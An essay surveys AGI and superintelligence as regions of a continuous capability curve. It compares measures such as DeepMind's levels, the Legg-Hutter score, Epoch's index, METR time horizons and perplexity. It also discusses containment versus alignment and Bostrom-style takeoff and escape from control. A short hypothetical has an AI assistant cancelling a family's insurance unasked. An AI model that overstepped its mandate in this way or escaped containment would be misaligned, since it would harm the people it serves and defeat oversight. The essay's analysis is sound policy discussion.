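# AGI and superintelligence as points on a capability curve, and whether containment should come before capability

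## What the terms mean and how the question arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a general system that far exceeds humans in virtually all domains. For most of the subject's history, writers treated AGI as an event and superintelligence as a larger event that would soon follow. Many researchers now think of both as regions of a capability curve, a continuous scale on which each new model is a little further along.

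If AGI arrived as a distinct event, people would at least know when to change the rules. On a smooth curve, no clear sign marks the point past which nobody can control a system, so somebody has to decide how far to increase capability before the safeguards have been shown to work.

### AGI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, puts AGI at roughly the level of the median person. Current models already outperform people at many tasks but aren't general enough to count as AGI. The first AGI will therefore be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

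Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must beat large groups of experts as well as the best individual. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outdo that group, perhaps ten times faster. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence first and have it do the job. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, fails the test however well it plays, because it does nothing else. A wide range of capability lies between AGI and this kind of superintelligence. They grant that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably count as a superintelligence of some sort, but they see no need for a finer division.

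Under other definitions, different machines would count as AGI. In 2018 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticises this standard for reducing social and scientific questions to economic ones. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft AI, reports a common view that AGI matches human performance at all tasks. A machine with the median person's skill at most things would probably fail both tests, since employers often pay for work by people who are better than the median at it, and the second test requires matching humans at every task.

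Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the shared term "AGI" hides a disagreement about goals, and they want researchers to stop using it to guide their work. Without an agreed definition, a law that took effect "at AGI" would be close to unworkable. The claim that systems keep getting more capable doesn't depend on a definition of AGI, but it does need some other measure of capability.

### Alignment and containment

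Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Containment means enforceable limits on what a system can reach, do or become, whatever its goals are. Suleyman describes containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it care enough about humans not to harm them.

Suppose a family puts an AI assistant in charge of its bills and tells it to keep spending down. The assistant decides to cancel the home insurance because that is the quickest saving. This is an alignment failure, because the family didn't want to lose its insurance. But if the assistant can only draft changes, and the bank and insurer act on them only after a family member approves, the family can reject the cancellation with little trouble. This assistant is contained but not aligned. Now suppose a better assistant works out what the family wants and does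 it, but has every password and no spending limit. It is aligned but not contained, so nothing would stop it from doing harm if a software update or a forged invoice changed how it behaved.

The example is easy in that the family can read a draft and see that it is bad. People may be unable to do this with the work of a system much more capable than they are. Suleyman points out that if a superintelligence continuously improved itself, people would also have to keep containing and aligning it for as long as it ran.

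Suleyman had earlier used the word containment much more broadly in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. There he wants to contain whole technologies, among them AI and synthetic biology. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), which his publisher has put online, defines containment as the ability to restrain a technology, and to shut it down if necessary, whether people are still developing it or already using it. In some circumstances, containment includes stopping a technology from spreading at all.

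In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, another extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) uses "containment" mostly to mean a set of guardrails made up of interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms. He warns against picturing it literally as a "magic box" with the technology sealed inside, and reserves the box for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. His favourite example of containment, in the Axios interview *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), is civil aviation, where strict licensing has made aircraft extraordinarily safe without sealing them away.

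Success at one kind of containment doesn't guarantee the other. A company could isolate its own model perfectly while a competitor gave away an equally capable one. A government could license every developer in the country, and one of their models could still escape the limits its developer had set. Limiting a single system is mostly a job for engineers and the company that runs it, whereas controlling a technology takes legislatures, regulators and probably treaties.

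Suleyman lists questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain, and most of the answers suggest that AI will be hard. It is general-purpose, consists largely of software, can operate with little oversight, and promises a large strategic advantage to whichever country gets ahead. The main factor making containment easier is that advanced chips need scarce materials, machines and knowledge, which Suleyman expects to help in the near term. He writes that containment seems impossible but also that it must be possible. That second claim is a hope, and he admits that regulation alone won't achieve containment. A review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology called it "ultimately unsatisfying" and found its policy proposals problematic. Suleyman has since narrowed his focus to superintelligence and the argument that containment must come first.

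### From an explosion to a continuum

The idea that machines might escape human control is older than any machine that could plausibly do so. Irving John Good, a mathematician at Oxford, gave the classic statement in a paper that citations date to either 1965 or 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

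*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. But Good attached a condition, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes in full: the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The control problem was therefore part of the idea from the start, and Good's answer was to let the machine solve it. He also passed quickly over the fact that, even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small or the work may take a long time.

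In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas, according to Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Bostrom saw enormous advantages in digital minds, because people can copy them, edit them, and expand their memory and processing power. Following the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he held that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is likely smaller than the distance between Einstein and a superintelligence. In a 2015 talk that the Cambridge research centre CSER excerpted, he said that "the train doesn't stop at humanville station". He imagined many years of hard work to build a machine at the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, with the machine passing the physicist Ed Witten a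 few moments later.

The reasoning behind the train rests on a simple relation, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and people. Later the system would pass what he called the crossover, after which its own work would drive most of its further improvement. If its effort then grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly when recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. The speed of improvement therefore depends largely on recalcitrance,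 which nobody knew how to measure. Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely but said that nobody could rule out a slow one.

Speed mattered so much to Bostrom because he did not expect intelligence to bring good intentions with it. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine as clever as Einstein could in principle have counting blades of grass as its only goal. But machines with very different goals would still have some of the same reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources. He considered an "oracle" that could only answer questions, which is in effect a containment measure. Brundage reports that, on Bostrom's analysis, most of the intuitively appealing safety measures in the book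 are surprisingly dangerous.

Several people doubted the explosion at the time. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no single project is likely to get far ahead of the world. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit both machines and humans. Grace thought the crossover was harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to matter. The example shows only that feedback can be weak when a tool does a small part of the work. It doesn't cover an AI system that does most of a laboratory's research.

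Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level machine might leap ahead by reading the whole internet. A participant in the same reading group asked why the machine would not have read most of it before reaching human level. This now looks like the most telling objection, because developers trained language models on a large part of the internet's text while the models were still well below human level at most tasks, and so used up that source of sudden improvement early.

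Genewein and colleagues start from a formal measure of intelligence, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, and note that scores on it form a continuum. They therefore see no need to specify exactly where AGI or superintelligence begins, as long as the two are far apart. They also suggest that society may face a series of transformative changes rather than a single large step when AGI arrives. For 70 years, the Turing test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation guided many in the field. Suleyman says AI effectively passed that milestone with hardly any acknowledgement.

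But Bostrom also put intelligence on a line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot along it, so the break with him is smaller than it looks. Progress along a continuum can also be fast or slow. The DeepMind report lists AI that speeds up AI research among its routes to superintelligence, and leaves open that progress may keep accelerating. The difference is that human level no longer seems a clear landmark. A system that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others reaches human level at different times for different tasks, and none of those times is an obvious point to stop.

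### Where a limit could act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its day. To build one, developers first gather enormous amounts of text, code and images and secure time on many thousands of specialised chips. In pretraining, which can run for months, the chips adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numerical settings, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Post-training turns this predictor into a usable assistant by training it further on good example answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks such as programming where software can check the result. Testing overlaps with training. Staff and outside specialists measure what the model can do, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and look for ways around its safeguards. The company may also use the model internally before release, so it can do good or harm before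 any customer has access. At release, some developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch how people use the model, restrict it or switch it off. Others publish the weights, after which anyone can copy and alter the model and nobody can recall it.

People who want to limit AI can intervene at several stages. A cap on computing power applies before training begins. A required test can delay further training, internal use or release. Controls on access apply afterwards, provided the developer has kept the weights private. All of these require someone to decide how capable is too capable. This raises the questions of whether capability is really a single curve, so that a limit can be set at a point on it, and whether progress along the curve should wait until containment works.

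## How AI systems are placed on one scale of capability

Setting a limit on AI capability requires a way to measure it. Researchers have built several measures, based on comparison with skilled people, a mathematical definition of intelligence, scores on public tests, how long tasks take people, and how well a model predicts text. Only the first two have produced definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and nobody can yet run a full test for either.

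### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades each AI system on performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The scheme is modeled on the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
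|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people hired online to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
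| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this would be ASI) |

From level 2 upwards, the scale compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. This makes the scale stricter than a comparison with all adults. Most adults can't read a chest X-ray, so a machine with very little ability could beat the median adult, but a Competent system has to match the median person who can read one.

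Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. AGI requires what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general but aren't required.

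Morris and colleagues grade a system on what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert, although most of its users couldn't write prompts well enough to get Expert images from it. They think Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's economic definition is closer to Exceptional AGI. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore just have different levels in mind.

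The weak point is the word "most". A tester can deny a system a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but awarding the level requires an agreed set of tasks and pass mark, and Morris and colleagues propose neither. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't consistently good at everything either, and they want testers to keep adding new tasks. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), describes the levels as a first step and finds that existing tests still don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

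According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects that the scheme has five grades of performance above "No AI" but treats generality as a yes-or-no property. It proposes five levels of generality instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. This seems right to me as a matter of measurement, because a system that could do all office work but nothing else would fit badly in either of the scheme's two columns.

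Morris and colleagues grade autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction or approval, on a separate scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the AI is a tool under a person's full control, such as a grammar checker. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when asked. At level 3 it is a collaborator that shares the work equally with a person, and at level 4 it is an expert that leads while people give guidance. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a company could own an Expert AGI and let it only answer questions. Separating the two scales is useful for thinking about containment because a developer can reduce a system's autonomy without making it less capable.

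### The Legg-Hutter score

Sixteen years before he co-wrote the paper on levels, Shane Legg had worked on the question of which tasks should count. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes every task that a computer could in principle set. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defines each part of it precisely.

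In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess. Chess and exams fit the same pattern. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so an agent's expected total reward always lies between 0 and 1.

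Because there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight that depends on its complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has a high K because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight:

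score = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

Suppose there were only two environments, with K of 1 and 3, and so weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one. Agent B's expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625

B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.3625

So A is the more intelligent agent on this measure. Under equal weights B would lead, with an average of 0.7 against 0.5.

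The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. Simple doesn't necessarily mean easy here, since even an elaborate environment is trivial if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

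A specialist therefore scores badly. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter calculate that a crude program with a table of which actions have led to reward would outscore it, because the program earns a little reward in almost every environment.

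The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, or strictly of the "reference machine" that runs the programs, because this affects the programs' lengths. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. If a different machine swapped the two complexities in the example, B would lead by 0.5125 to 0.1625. Legg and Hutter regard the choice as a small matter, because changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, and that number is small for reasonable machines. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial", citing later work by Hutter.

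A bigger obstacle is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concludes that the measure isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly, and proposes an approximation. Legg and Hutter defend the measure by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence even though they can't check any sequence for every possible pattern, so they rely on many partial checks. I find this persuasive as a defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a regulator. Legg and Hutter also don't know where people would fall on the scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they suspect that people might not score so highly in other kinds of complex environments.

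Legg and Hutter show that the formula has a maximum score, which AIXI would achieve. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and by the evidence so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

This measure underlies the continuum in Genewein and colleagues' June 2026 report, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, though the report doesn't try to calculate any scores. They equate their AGI, set at the level of the median person, with Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, set at the level of the median skilled adult, although the median person is an easier standard for specialist work. Their ASI has to beat tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. That is well above the top level in Morris and colleagues' table, where a system only has to beat every individual. Beyond AGI and ASI they put an endpoint,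 Universal AI, which they identify with AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach it.

Their ASI may be a single system or a collective of millions of copies. They also considered defining a system as superintelligent once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance. They rejected this definition partly because people with good AI tools might keep contributing for a long time, which could set the bar far higher.

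Universal AI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with the procedure that trains a language model, not the finished model. A finished model could beat AIXI on a particular set of tests because it has already been trained. Given the same training data, though, AIXI would eventually win as the tests became broader. The theoretical scale is also smooth, while the abilities of real systems can be very uneven.

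### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Tests of real models mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. One benchmark covers only a short stretch of the curve. Weak models all score close to zero on it, and a few years later strong models all score close to 100%, so it can't separate the models within either group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By June 2026 the index was using 41 benchmarks.

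The method comes from educational testing, where examiners sometimes have to compare students who sat different exams. Say that one model took an easy test, another took a hard test, and a third took both. The third model's two results show how much harder the hard test is, which allows a comparison of the other two. Epoch does this for all its models and benchmarks at once. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that this formula fits the observed scores as well as possible:

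expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same model should score 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

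Epoch calculates capability from test results alone, without assuming how it relates to a model's release date, developer or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since more extreme scores carry little information. Each published figure is the average of a range of plausible values and comes with a 90% interval.

The units are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship that month, gives it 167. By the formula above, a model at 167 would score about 85% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI can therefore tell us almost nothing more about models of that strength, and the index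 can continue only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

No point on this scale is marked AGI or ASI. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own an abstract number, and publishes charts that convert it into expected benchmark scores. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to the scale, from an average human up to committees of experts. To fit people and machines on one scale, the group had to leave out eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and it describes the result as "arguably quite objectionable". It then moved to four separate scales. If the position of human level depends on which benchmarks researchers leave out, it is a weak basis for a legal threshold.

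The spacing of the points is questionable too. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. Rises from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are both 15 points because of how psychologists construct the scale, which isn't evidence that the two gains in ability are equal. Similarly, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 may not represent the same amount of progress as the next 20. The index is much better at ordering models than at measuring the distances between them. It is still useful, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind it, uses the common scale to make simple forecasts and look for sudden accelerations.

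### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures capability in hours of human work, which are easier to grasp than index points. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. A model with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in minutes.

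METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and times skilled people on them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and records its successes and failures. Models usually do worse as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch uses, to the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln H − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are H divided by t. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have odds of 2 to 1 on a half-hour task, or 67%, and odds of 1 to 2 on a two-hour task, or 33%. It would reach 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. An employer who needs reliable work should therefore consider a much shorter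 horizon than the 50% horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, it added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

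The figure is given as "at least" because METR had too few tasks long enough to measure it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length, and long tasks are expensive to produce because skilled people must be paid to spend days on each one. With only a few long tasks, luck can change the estimate a lot. If there were ten tasks of 20 hours each and β were still 1, a model that solved seven would have odds of 7 to 3 and an estimated horizon of about 47 hours. Solving one more would raise the estimate to 80 hours. METR also has to extend the curve past its longest tasks, where it has no evidence about the curve's shape. METR described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

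METR's scale has no threshold for AGI, and a long time horizon on programming tasks is weak evidence that a system is general. The method also cannot measure ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because nobody is going to pay for the human baseline. That baseline would take 20,000 experts each working 2,000 hours a year for ten years, or 400 million hours in total.

### Perplexity

All the tests so far eventually stop being useful. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't lose its usefulness in the same way, which is a large part of its appeal to OpenAI.

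Language models work through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its loss on the token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the one that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Testers average the loss over a body of text that the model hasn't seen in training. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

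perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means that the model's uncertainty about each token is about the same as if there were 7.4 equally likely options. A loss of 1.9 nats gives a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 6.7.

Prediction can draw on a good deal of ability. For example, a model that can add will better predict the total at the bottom of an invoice. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that later training mainly draws out existing abilities. He also treats prediction and compression as equivalent. A program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits by using short codes for likely continuations.

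Pachocki reports the loss itself, which he calls log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's current main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Later OpenAI models have scored below 0.8. If these figures are in nats, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7 and a loss of 0.8 is a perplexity of 2.2. The figures are low partly because the test set is OpenAI's own code, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

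Pachocki's case for perplexity is mostly historical. OpenAI has tracked it for years, while the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated by about GPT-4. Each large fall in perplexity came with abilities nobody had specifically aimed for, such as GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples and GPT-4's ability to make good use of step-by-step reasoning. When OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began to solve open problems in mathematics that the company had been posing for more than a year. Pachocki adds that the measure would still work if AI systems took over much of the research. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want to use it alongside other evaluations as a basis for shared capability thresholds.

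The history suggests that lower perplexity leads to new abilities, but it doesn't prove it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the leap in mathematics happened but points out that almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Perplexity could have fallen alongside the new ability without causing it.

Pachocki concedes that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare, because developers train on different data and use different test sets. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 250 nats. The first splits the text into 250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.7. The second splits it into 200 tokens, so its average loss is 1.25 and its perplexity is 3.5. The second model looks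 much worse, although both predict the text equally well. Measured per byte, both models have the same loss, about 0.36 bits.

Suleyman has suggested this unit for comparisons between laboratories. Microsoft didn't need it for its own MAI-2 Base model, because OpenAI let it use its test set and the two companies split text the same way. thezvi reports that the Microsoft model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can therefore make a fair comparison when they cooperate, but the Greek trade publication Infocom, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, notes that third parties can't verify figures that come from OpenAI's internal code.

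Pachocki's other main caveat is more damaging. Perplexity measures the predictor that comes out of pretraining and misses later improvements. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models far more capable but doesn't lower their perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, which was released between them, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and its time horizon is about 60 times as long. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed most of the progress of those years. Pretraining has improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, though the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be partly an artefact of measurement.

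Perplexity also has a minimum, because no model can predict every token of a real text with certainty, and nobody knows what that minimum is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller and smaller reductions in perplexity will accompany larger and larger increases in ability. If he is right, equal steps in perplexity represent even less equal changes in ability than equal steps on Epoch's index do, and the most dangerous part of the scale is the hardest to interpret. No value of perplexity corresponds to AGI or superintelligence. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

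## What a single scale leaves out

Each of these measures gives a system a single number or level, which makes it easy to state a limit. But two systems with the same score can differ greatly in their abilities and the dangers they pose, and a small rise in the score can make a large difference to what a system gets done.

### Uneven ability

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* replaces the single score with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

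Suppose one system beats 60% of people on each of ten faculties, and another beats 90% of people on six of those faculties but only 15% on the other four. Both average 60%, but the second would probably fail at some tasks that most people manage. The framework's designers expect any system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail in this way, though they say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical work.

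The profile also makes "human level" a harder standard than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher, but probably still well below half. A system that beat the median on every faculty would therefore do something most people can't.

The framework profiles only imaginary systems, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these profiles. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. We can't tell from these scores how uneven Astra's abilities are unless we know how people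 do on both tests, because the tests differ in difficulty.

Trying a model on real work gives a better idea of the gaps. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for original research on entrepreneurship. The model chose the question, found the data and estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't preregister the study, though he had asked it to.

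Mollick then had the model recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. The model could fix such problems in minutes once he pointed them out, but it didn't find them on its own. He calls this "Jagged AGI" and says that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors. These are one user's trials, and he sometimes couldn't tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or a vague instruction of his own. Still, benchmarks would probably miss such gaps. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) observes that benchmarks mostly reward well-specified tasks, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and information is incomplete.

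Even so, abilities tend to improve together, which supports using a single scale. Epoch's index would fit its benchmark scores badly if performance on one benchmark had little relation to performance on the others. And if one system beats another on all ten faculties, it is more capable however we weight them. But when each system leads on some faculties, their order depends on the weights, as it did in the Legg-Hutter example. So a single scale is fairly safe for comparing models released several years apart, but much less so for comparing close rivals.

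### One model, two scores

A score also depends on how testers run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and discover the goal. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives Astra's results with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its input, its memory and the tools it can use. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

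| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it did 34 points better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

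OpenAI had found the likely reason in July 2026, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

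OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted its point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer.

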